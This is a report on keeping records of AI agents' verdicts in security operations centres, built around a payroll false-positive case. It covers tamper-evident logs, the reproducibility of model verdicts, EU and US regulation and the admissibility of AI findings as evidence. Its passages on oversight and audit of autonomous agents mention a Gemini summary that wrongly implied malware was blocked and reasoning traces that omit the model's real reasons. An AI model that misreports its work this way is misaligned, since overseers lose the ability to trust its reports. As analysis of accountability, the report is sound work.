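VCT keeps the alternative answers when a user asks the model to answer again. This would be valuable in a SOC because models can give different verdicts on the same alert, and without this record an analyst could ask three times and keep only the answer they wanted. VCT also detects when a company shows different histories to two of a user's devices, because the devices compare the signed values they have received.

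VCT combines the hashes using Merkle trees, which hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a set of about 1,000, its owner needs to show the entry and about ten hashes, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A company could use this to give a court the payroll record without disclosing its other incidents.

Protecting the record with hashes and signatures takes little storage or time. In a test with 100 exchanges of realistic length, they took up about 21 KB, or 0.9% of the text they protected. Adding an exchange took about 9 milliseconds, excluding network and model time. The test used a prototype on one computer, so a busy service might be slower, but the cryptography is unlikely to stop a company from keeping a good record.

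VCT would need changes before a SOC could use it. It records an exchange only after the model has answered, so a failed request would leave no entry, and a reviewer of the payroll case would want to know about a failed search. It was also designed for conversations, whereas an agent's record has to include searches, policy rules and actions. Two signatures don't help if both signers want the same false record, and the vendor and the payroll company might both prefer one that blames the analyst, so an outsider should also hold a copy of the signed value.

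Vela and Pellicer draw on earlier research to distinguish four levels of assurance:

1. The organisation logs who accessed the evidence, with no cryptographic check for changes.
2. A hash chain makes changes detectable, but an administrator could still tamper with the chain itself.
3. Digital signatures also show who is responsible for each entry.
4. A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, removes the need to trust a single keeper.

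Their own system, MODEXRE, which classifies network traffic for forensic investigations, is at the second level. They chose that level to keep the system simple, and they plan to add signatures. They also note that many blockchain proposals are never used outside the laboratory. For most companies, adding signatures and regularly sending a hash to an outsider would probably provide much of the benefit of the fourth level with far less infrastructure.

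### Why running the model again may give another verdict

An auditor may not be able to check the payroll verdict by giving the same alert to the same model. Under the ISO/IEC definitions used in forensic science, a process is repeatable if it gives the same results in the same test environment, and reproducible if it gives the same results in a different one, for example with another computer and operator. Analysis by a language model in a security product may be neither.

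The model may have changed, because vendors replace and retire versions. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't verify that a given name still refers to the same model. MODEXRE freezes its model and stores a hash of it, so an investigator can confirm that the model used in a case is the one its developers tested. This is practical for a small model on the investigator's own computer, but with a hosted model, only the company that runs it could offer the same proof.

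The data may also have changed. If the agent searches the logs again in June, it may find records that arrived late or miss ones that the company has since deleted. A fair replay therefore has to give the model the stored results of the original searches, which is another reason to keep them.

Chance also affects the answer, because language models usually choose each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. But even then the answer can vary, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. If a computer kept three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice would give 1.00, because each sum would round back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first would give 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A busy server may order its calculations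 differently from one request to the next. If two words are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model chooses, and therefore everything it writes afterward.

Das and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all six reports but did not fix a random seed, the number that makes random choices repeatable. A different company ran the Qwen model for each of the two phones, and the researchers did not test whether a second run would produce the same reports.

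A single replay therefore proves little. Suppose a model outputs "stolen credentials" 60% of the time and "benign" 40% of the time for the payroll alert. Two runs will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The second run could easily give a different verdict even if nobody had forged the log, and a matching verdict would not show that the model was reliable.

Many replays are more informative than one. If 19 out of 20 runs gave "stolen credentials", the original verdict was typical of the model, and the company should look for the cause in the instructions or the data. If only 11 did, the verdict was close to a coin toss, and the company relied on it to decide whether to take payroll offline. But replays can't recover the original output if the company didn't save it.

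### An intact record can contain a false conclusion

A frozen model and a hash chain provide little evidence that a judgement is accurate. When Vela and Pellicer gave MODEXRE recorded traffic from their own computer, it labelled all 111 events as attacks, although a manual check confirmed that the traffic was legitimate. Recalculating every hash would not have revealed the mistake, and running the same frozen model again would have repeated it.

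One cause was that the system counted events without allowing for the length of the recording, which was only 16 seconds, so ordinary activity looked like a sustained attack. Another was that its training process taught models to distinguish only "normal" from "attack", even when the data named the type of attack. A model trained with this fault had scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. After the researchers corrected the faults, the system labelled about 87% of the events as normal.

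Good records helped explain the fault. The file describing the faulty model had an empty field where the names of the attack types should have been, and scores showing how much each measurement had influenced a verdict pointed to the event count. But the evidence that something was wrong came from people who knew what the computer had really been doing, such as the contractor in the payroll case.

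### What full logging costs

Records of the AI's analysis take up little storage. If a company handles 3,000 alerts a day and keeps 200 KB for each, enough for the instructions, search results and output, it will collect about 220 GB in a year, which fits on a laptop. The telemetry that the records link to can be far larger. If the company deletes it after 90 days, a hash in the record will still prove that a cited log entry existed, but nobody will be able to read the entry. The company therefore has to save the log entries that each verdict cites, and preferably everything the agent's searches returned, for as long as a dispute could arise or the law requires.

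The storage medium can fail too. Guttman and colleagues advise against solid-state drives for long-term storage because they need power from time to time to retain their data. A company that copied the payroll record to such a drive and left the drive in a drawer might find the record unreadable by the time a case came to trial.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete record copies whatever the agent read. The record could include employees' messages and bank details, and the names of people the agent wrongly suspected. Nelson and colleagues warn that incident records can contain details of security weaknesses and of users who may have acted improperly, and want only authorised staff to have access to them.

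Deleting personal data from a hash chain normally breaks the chain. A company can avoid this by storing the data separately and putting only their hash in the chain. The hash can still reveal the data if they are short. An eight-digit bank account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, provided the company deletes that number along with the data.

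The record would also help an attacker. Entry 6 shows that the agent acts alone at a confidence of 0.90, and entry 2 shows that it can't see the maintenance calendar. An intruder who read them would know to pose as a contractor. The company should therefore limit who can read the record. It should also keep the record on a system that neither the agent nor an ordinary administrator can alter.

Vendors may refuse to give customers the instructions behind a verdict, to protect their own secrets. They could instead give customers a hash of the instructions each time the instructions change. If a court later ordered the vendor to disclose version 14, the customer could use the hash to check that it had received the instructions the agent was using that Saturday, rather than a version edited later.

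## What do regulators and auditors require?

Most regulators and auditors require less than the ten-entry record in the payroll case. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on AI logs and human oversight, but they don't apply to most security tools. Laws that apply to a SOC, such as NIS2 and DORA, cover how an organisation manages security and reports incidents, whether a person or an AI made the judgement.

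### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and let the vendor and the deployer monitor how it works. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article gives only the purposes of the log, so a log could satisfy it without recording any of the model's reasoning.

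Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They also need to stay aware of automation bias, which is named in the article.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. An employer that sent one analyst 300 approval requests in a shift would have trouble showing it had provided that support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

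The deployer must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. With a cloud product, the vendor may hold most of them. Six months may be too short if the AI misses an attack, because a company that discovers the intruder after eight months could have lawfully deleted the log of the AI's mistaken verdict.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says an organisation can prove oversight with a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the route for escalation and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisation chart isn't proof. Entries 6 and 7 of the payroll record would show an auditor that the company had no reviewer on Saturday night.

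### Why most security tools fall outside the high-risk rules

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties or exemptions by itself.

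The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adopt the same reading. A tool used solely for cybersecurity falls outside the infrastructure category because it has no direct safety role. One example is an AI honeypot (a decoy that attracts attackers) that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. Acting without a person's approval therefore doesn't by itself bring a security tool into this category. The Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, and says a vendor can't exempt a high-risk system merely by requiring human involvement.

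The word "solely" leaves some tools in doubt. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists cybersecurity monitoring of electricity grid networks as not high-risk. That tool analyses network traffic and alerts security staff, and it operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid. The page lists as high-risk an AI that detects anomalies in grid operating data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown. An agent that watches for intruders and can also disconnect a substation's controller fits neither example well. Its vendor would have to assess whether it directly protects people or equipment from physical harm. Even if it does, the draft treats it as high-risk only if the operator's government has formally identified the operator as critical.

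The payroll agent is an easier case because a payroll server at an ordinary company isn't critical infrastructure, and late wages are a financial loss. If a vendor told this company that Article 12 required it to buy better logging, the vendor would almost certainly be wrong, though the logging might still be useful.

Two other routes into the high-risk category are easier to overlook. The first is employment. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, and the Commission's draft gives employee risk profiling as an example of evaluating behaviour. Many security products profile employees to find insiders who might steal data. The draft exempts systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" for medical or safety reasons or to protect property and company assets, which should cover an ordinary insider-threat tool. An employer would find it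 hard to claim the exemption once managers started using the scores in appraisals. An employer that repurposes a purchased product this way can also take on the vendor's duties under the Act.

The second is product safety. High-risk systems also include safety components of products such as medical devices and machinery, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. In its draft on these products, the European Commission says that Recital 55's exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. A security component in a regulated product can therefore be high-risk if its failure could endanger people or property, and a false positive counts as a failure. For example, an infusion pump's built-in AI that blocks suspicious commands could injure a patient if it blocked a nurse's genuine change of dose. A hospital security agent that watches the whole network is harder to describe as part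 of the pump, even though it could do the same harm by isolating the wrong machine.

The European Commission notes that these guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The May draft also predates a change to the definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if the vendor intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

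### When the AI Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published nine days before then, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

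Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management for AI providers. Vendors still have no harmonised standard for what an adequate AI log contains.

Article 4 already applies to AI systems at every level of risk, so it does cover a SOC. It originally required vendors and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the Omnibus, they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The payroll company might meet this duty by teaching analysts how its agent can fail, for example because it can't see the maintenance calendar.

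### NIS2 and DORA make management responsible

NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) sets cybersecurity duties for medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. It binds them through national laws, so the details differ by country, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing those laws. Whether the payroll company is covered depends on its sector. An outsourced security provider is usually covered, because the directive names managed security services.

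Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and requires the body's members to take training. National law must allow the management body to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. For organisations the directive calls essential, countries must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, authorities can seek to ban a chief executive temporarily from exercising managerial functions.

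The directive lists incident handling and supplier security among the required measures, so the board must oversee an AI agent that handles incidents. Nothing in Article 20 suggests that directors must approve each rule in a policy gate. But a board that did not know the agent could take servers offline would struggle to show that it had overseen its use. A short entry in the board minutes recording what the agent may do, what it gets wrong and who can stop it would be far better evidence than a general approval of "AI tools".

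A 2024 EU implementing regulation (2024/2690) adds technical detail for managed security providers and some other digital businesses. They must log their incident response activities, record evidence and protect their logs from unauthorised changes. If a provider runs the payroll agent, the agent's isolation of a server is an incident response activity, but the regulation does not mention the agent's reasons for isolating it.

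DORA (Regulation 2022/2554) has applied directly to banks, insurers and most other EU financial companies since January 2025. A company's management body is ultimately responsible for managing technology risk, and the company remains fully responsible for its compliance when it buys services from others. A bank therefore can't excuse itself to its supervisor by saying that a vendor's agent made the decision. DORA's detailed rules also require companies to protect logs against tampering and deletion but don't specify a method, so a bank wouldn't need a hash chain specifically.

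If a technology service supports a critical or important function at a financial company, DORA requires the contract to give the company and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank could rely on those rights if a vendor refused to show it the instructions behind a verdict, but the payroll company would have to negotiate for them.

### When an AI verdict starts the clock

Each of the main reporting laws sets a deadline that runs from something the organisation knows or decides:

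| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report within a month of the notification |
| DORA | Classifying an incident as major | Within 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, final report within a month of the intermediate one |
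| GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Missing details in stages |
| US securities rule | Deciding that an incident is material to investors | Within four business days | Amendment when missing details are known |

All four are binding on the organisations they cover. If a financial company recognises an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that point to report it under DORA. The US rule, which the SEC adopted in 2023, applies to companies with publicly traded shares. It requires them to judge whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, so they can't delay the report by putting off that judgment.

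In the payroll case, the agent concluded at 02:10 on Saturday that someone had stolen credentials. If its conclusion counted as the company's awareness, and the incident was significant, the NIS2 early warning would be due at 02:10 on Sunday. The contractor didn't clear up the mistake until Monday morning.

None of the four rules specifies whether a company counts as knowing what its software has concluded. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its guidance that an organisation is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data have been compromised. It allows a short investigation first. A company could argue that an unreviewed AI verdict at 0.93 confidence is only the start of that investigation. A regulator could answer that the company was certain enough to take payroll offline. The regulator's argument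 is weaker if the agent only recommends actions, because the company has not yet acted on the conclusion.

A company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who reviews an automatic isolation for reporting purposes, and how soon. That person has to be reachable even on a Saturday night, because a review on Monday would miss a 24-hour limit if the attack were real.

Reporting an attack that turns out to be a contractor's activity is usually a small mistake. Under NIS2, notifying doesn't by itself increase an organisation's liability, and later reports can correct the first. A hasty filing by a listed company can do more harm, because investors may sell before the company corrects the error. The SEC's filing deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, so people have a chance to check the AI's verdict before anything becomes public.

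The company may still have duties after it discovers the false positive, because the isolation can itself be an incident. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. This definition doesn't require an attacker, and the early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act. The payroll isolation made data and a service unavailable. Whether it was significant would depend on how badly it disrupted the company's services, how much money the company lost, and whether paying 4,000 people late counts as considerable damage to them.

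The GDPR raises the same issue, because the Board's guidance treats a temporary loss of access to personal data as a breach, except during planned maintenance. The isolation wasn't planned, even if the contractor's job was. The employer would have to document the breach, and would also have to notify the authority unless a risk to the employees was unlikely. That exception may not apply, since some of them might miss a rent payment. An incident team that marks the case "false positive, no further action" on Monday could easily overlook these duties.

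If the agent closes the alert instead, no reporting deadline starts running on Saturday. If investigators then find the intruder on Tuesday at 10:00 and confirm that the bank details were stolen, the GDPR notice is due by 10:00 on Friday. If NIS2 covers the company, it must also send an early warning by 10:00 on Wednesday and a fuller notification by 10:00 on Friday. If the company is also listed in the US and decides on Thursday that the theft is material, it has until the following Wednesday to tell investors, assuming no public holidays.

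The agent's mistake alone probably does not make the company late in reporting. Both NIS2 and the GDPR require an adequate way to detect attacks, so a regulator could still ask whether relying on the agent was adequate. If the company had overwritten "benign" with "stolen credentials", it might appear to have known about the theft since Saturday.

A wrong summary can have the same effect as a wrong verdict. At Google, one of Gemini's summaries wrongly implied that malware had been blocked before it ran. A privacy officer who read only that summary might conclude that there was nothing to report.

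Outsourcing adds a delay to breach reporting. Under the GDPR, a provider that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the European Data Protection Board considers the customer aware of the breach once the provider has reported it. The GDPR doesn't set a deadline in hours for this notice, so the customer's contract should set one. The contract should also specify whether the provider must notify the customer when its AI agent reaches a verdict or only after a person confirms it.

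### Advice from NIST and the cyber agencies

Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance, including the incident response recommendations in Special Publication 800-61 revision 3 (Nelson et al.), unless a contract, regulator or law requires it. The publication recommends recording investigators' actions and makes no exception for software. The most sensible reading is that this covers an AI agent's searches, including those that found nothing.

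NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people oversee an AI system. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers using AI for cyber defence, protecting AI systems and resisting attacks that use AI. A preliminary draft is a weak basis for an audit finding, but companies can use it to anticipate auditors' questions.

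National agencies are more cautious where a mistake could cause physical harm. Also in December 2025, the US and Australian cyber agencies and several partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. They advise operators to plan for the AI's failure and keep people responsible for safety decisions, and they warn against letting language models make those decisions. The principles are also advisory, but they could carry some legal weight after an accident, because a court deciding whether an operator took reasonable care may consider what the authorities had recommended.

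### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 auditors ask for

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. No general law requires certification, but customers often do. An auditor checks whether the organisation has identified its risks, chosen suitable controls and applied them. The controls in the 2022 edition include assessing security events to decide which are incidents, responding to incidents under documented procedures, preserving evidence, and producing and protecting logs.

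A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, advises organisations to record the results of each assessment and decision in enough detail for others to verify them later. An auditor could reasonably ask how anyone would verify a record that says only "benign". But the standard is guidance, and auditors have long accepted a ticket with a short explanation and a name as a record of a human decision, so they may accept the same from an AI agent.

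The "SOC" in SOC 2 stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. An independent accountant writes a SOC 2 report about a service company, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The criteria require the company to monitor for unusual activity, evaluate security events and respond to incidents under a defined programme.

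The auditor tests the controls that the company has described. If the company says that an analyst reviews every alert, but an agent has been closing most of them, the auditor should report an exception. A company that introduces an agent therefore has to rewrite its controls, for example to say that the agent closes alerts of certain types and an analyst rechecks 50 of them each week. The auditor will then want the list of closed alerts, a sample of the weekly checks, and proof that someone with authority approved the agent's permissions and any later changes to them. This is close to entry 6 of the payroll record.

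Such an audit can find that nobody did the weekly checks, but it is a poor way to find wrong verdicts. At the rate of missed attacks in the worked example of 1,000 alerts, a sample of 25 closures would have about a 1.3% chance of including a missed attack. Even then, the auditor would normally check whether the ticket was complete, not reinvestigate the alert. A clean SOC 2 report is therefore no evidence that a vendor's agent is accurate.

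ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems, is more relevant. Like the AI Act, it focuses on events. It calls for organisations to decide when an AI system should keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use.

### Does anyone require the reasoning?

These cybersecurity laws and audit standards require logs, a record of what the organisation decided and did, and often proof that the right person approved the control, but none expressly requires the organisation to keep the model's reasoning. NIS2's final report must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. After a mistaken isolation, the root cause might be that the agent had no access to the maintenance calendar, which would be hard to establish from a record containing only "isolated, 02:10". In practice, the company therefore needs the evidence behind the verdict to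 explain the cause, although NIS2's reporting duty doesn't specify what to store.

The laws that come closest to requiring reasons for decisions are those that protect the individuals the decisions are about. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, covering the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It excludes the critical infrastructure category, so it would not cover a security tool that was high-risk under that heading. It might cover an insider-risk score used to dismiss someone.

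The GDPR already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Locking an account for a morning probably isn't significant enough. A contractor would have a much stronger claim if an agent's verdict automatically ended their access and therefore their work. The EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that a person affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

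"Actually applied" is a demanding standard for a language model, because a reasoning trace that doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict would not meet it. The company would need its own tests of what changes the agent's verdicts, and security auditors are unlikely to have asked it to keep such tests on record.

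## Would a court accept the AI's findings as evidence?

A US court would almost certainly admit the payroll server's logs, but it would probably want a human expert before it accepted an AI's conclusion about what the logs mean.

Whether a court accepts the AI's conclusion depends largely on why a party offers it. If the company sues the vendor over the mistaken isolation, it will show the court the AI's conclusion, "stolen credentials", to explain why the server went offline. The court doesn't need to accept that conclusion as true, because the company's case is that it was wrong.

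In the opposite case, the agent closes the alert and investigators find the intruder on Tuesday. Suppose an AI then writes an incident report concluding that a thief took the password from the contractor's laptop, and the company sues the contractor for failing to protect it. The company's case now depends on the AI's conclusion being true. The logs show which account ran the command, when, and from what network address, but not who was typing or how that person got the password.

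The US Justice Department draws a similar line in a February 2026 letter, published in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts. The department lists records that courts routinely admit without an expert, including logs of who accessed a computer system, when and from where. But it usually calls an expert to argue, for example, that a gap in a log means someone deleted information.

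| Evidence | What it is meant to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Log record of the command | "temp-admin" ran it at 02:10 | Authentication |
| Agent's verdict on Saturday | Why the server went offline | Authentication |
| Analyst's note on Monday | The contractor said the job was his | Hearsay |
| AI's incident report | A thief took the password from the laptop | Reliability of the conclusion |

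### Authentication and hearsay

To authenticate a document, a party has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The federal rules let a qualified person certify a computer-generated record or a copy of electronic data in writing instead of testifying. Matching hashes are a common way to show that a copy is exact. The payroll company's tamper-evident log and chain of custody would help authenticate the incident report, but authentication would establish only that the AI wrote the report, not that a thief took the password.

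Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so an automatic log entry usually isn't hearsay. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). He writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

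What people write in the case file can still be hearsay. The analyst's Monday note might qualify for the business records exception, which covers records that an organisation routinely makes at the time of the events. But the note also repeats what the contractor said, and the contractor doesn't work for the company, so that statement needs its own exception. It would be easier to call the contractor as a witness. An AI summary that mixes log entries with remarks from emails and chats has the same problem, but it is harder to notice, which is another reason to link each statement to its source.

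English civil courts are more relaxed. They generally admit hearsay and let the judge decide how much weight it deserves.

### Rule 702 and Daubert

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions. The party offering one must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
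- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that judges must assess the reliability of scientific evidence before a jury hears it. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. State courts have their own rules, and some rely mainly on general acceptance.

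The payroll company would have trouble with the error rate. A confidence of 0.93 in the incident report would be only the model's own estimate. The court would want to know how often the AI is right about the source of a stolen password, in cases where someone established the truth independently. A vendor's accuracy figure for triage doesn't measure that. CrowdStrike's researchers found that even a properly measured rate can go out of date within a week.

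The usual solution is to have a human expert examine the logs and the laptop and form an opinion. The AI's report then serves as a lead, and the company may never need to put it in evidence. But the expert has to do more than repeat the report. The committee's papers describe two cases in which experts relied on tools they couldn't explain. In one, *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used a program's score for the importance of patents but couldn't say how the program calculated it.

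In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered testimony from an expert who had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. He couldn't remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had used. The court got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt into Copilot, and it found no evidence that the tool was reliable. A stored prompt would have shown the court what the expert had asked, but it wouldn't have made the answer correct.

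### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it is unclear whether it would apply if the payroll company submitted the AI's report without a witness, or called a technician who had only run the tool. The committee drafted Rule 707 to cover these cases. Under it, a machine's output would have to meet the Rule 702 standards if the same output would count as expert opinion coming from a person.

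The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The public comment period opened in August 2025, and the committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings.

In its letter, the Justice Department called the proposal "a technology-centered solution in search of a problem". It argued that the rule would be unnecessary for evidence that needs an expert, because Rule 702 already covers it. For evidence that doesn't need one, such as access logs, the department said the rule would be harmful because it would only give lawyers an excuse to challenge it. The department also warned that a party that hired an expert in case of a challenge would be back under Rule 702, while a party that hired nobody might face a challenge after the deadline for naming an expert had passed.

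AAJ (2026), a US association of trial lawyers, shared some of these concerns and doubted that courts would apply the rule only where the committee intended. In hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and finding none as of January 2026.

Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender service in Idaho, told the committee that the lack of reported cases proves little because trial judges often settle such questions without a written opinion. She wrote that prosecutors already introduce the output of analytical tools through police witnesses who can't explain how the tools work. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, argued that if an expert who relies on an AI must show that it is reliable, the same requirement should apply when there is no expert.

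The department's prosecutors use such tools and Owens's office defends people against them, so both sides have an interest. Capra's argument is hard to answer on principle. The department's strongest point is about where to draw the line. In security software, for example, an alert that labels a command "unusual" already contains a small inference, and it isn't obvious whether that makes it a log entry or an opinion.

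The department also noted that courts typically admit a record that an AI drafted and a person reviewed, because a person was involved. That review is weak assurance for a security verdict, because reviewers often accept an AI's mistakes, as they did in Bono's phishing trial.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but decided not to advance it. Under the new version, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee preferred this version to a stricter draft that would always have required an expert, both before and at trial.

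The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs were good enough to support the output;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it;
- whether the other side has learned enough about how and why it works.

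If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result, although validation studies could overcome the problem. Relying on validation studies would suit language models better than demanding their true reasons, which their written reasoning often omits. Under this approach, the payroll agent's missing maintenance calendar would be an evidence problem as well as a security problem, because the agent needed the calendar as an input.

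The committee took the subject up again in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would require anyone who claims that an item was fabricated with AI to produce some evidence first. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is probably authentic. The draft isn't limited to pictures and sound, so it could apply to a forged log. Capra has suggested that gaps in the chain of custody and inconsistent timestamps could support a claim of fabrication.

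Neither rule is in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Rule 707 could not take effect before mid-2029, based on the timetable Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) gave in May. Ontario may move sooner. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the province's civil rules committee has drafted rules and expected to have the text ready in November.

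### England's presumption and the Post Office

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless a challenger produces evidence that it wasn't. The party relying on the computer then has to prove that it worked.

A 1984 statute required parties in criminal cases to show that a computer was operating properly before they used its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered the requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. That left the common-law presumption, which courts had long applied to mechanical instruments.

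The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

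The Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the Post Office had also failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Both this failure and the presumption were causes, and they reinforced each other. A branch manager had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have contained it.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing how criminal courts treat evidence produced by software. A reform limited to criminal cases would leave the presumption in place for a civil claim like the payroll company's.

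The presumption is poorly suited to an AI verdict. Horizon was faulty when it reported shortfalls that didn't exist, but the payroll agent was working as designed when it mistook a contractor for a thief, because its makers expected it to be wrong some of the time. Proof that the software was working properly would therefore do little to show that this verdict was right. If a court relied on the presumption anyway, the contractor would have to challenge the agent without access to its instructions, searches or error rate, much as branch managers had to challenge Horizon.

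### What the other side can demand

During discovery, which English courts call disclosure, each side can demand relevant documents from the other if the cost is proportionate. These can include prompts, search results, reasoning traces and earlier verdicts that the company has stored. In the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

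Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection may apply. The privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation, although a court can order disclosure of the facts in it if the other side has a strong enough need.

*In re Capital One* (2020) shows how narrow the second protection can be for incident response. After a breach exposed data on about 100 million Americans, Capital One's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The bank already had Mandiant on retainer for the same kind of work, and at first paid for the investigation from that retainer. It later shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would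 have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit.

The case for protecting an AI agent's record is even weaker. The payroll agent analysed the alert at 02:10 on Saturday as part of its routine work. No lawyer had requested the analysis, and nobody was expecting a lawsuit.

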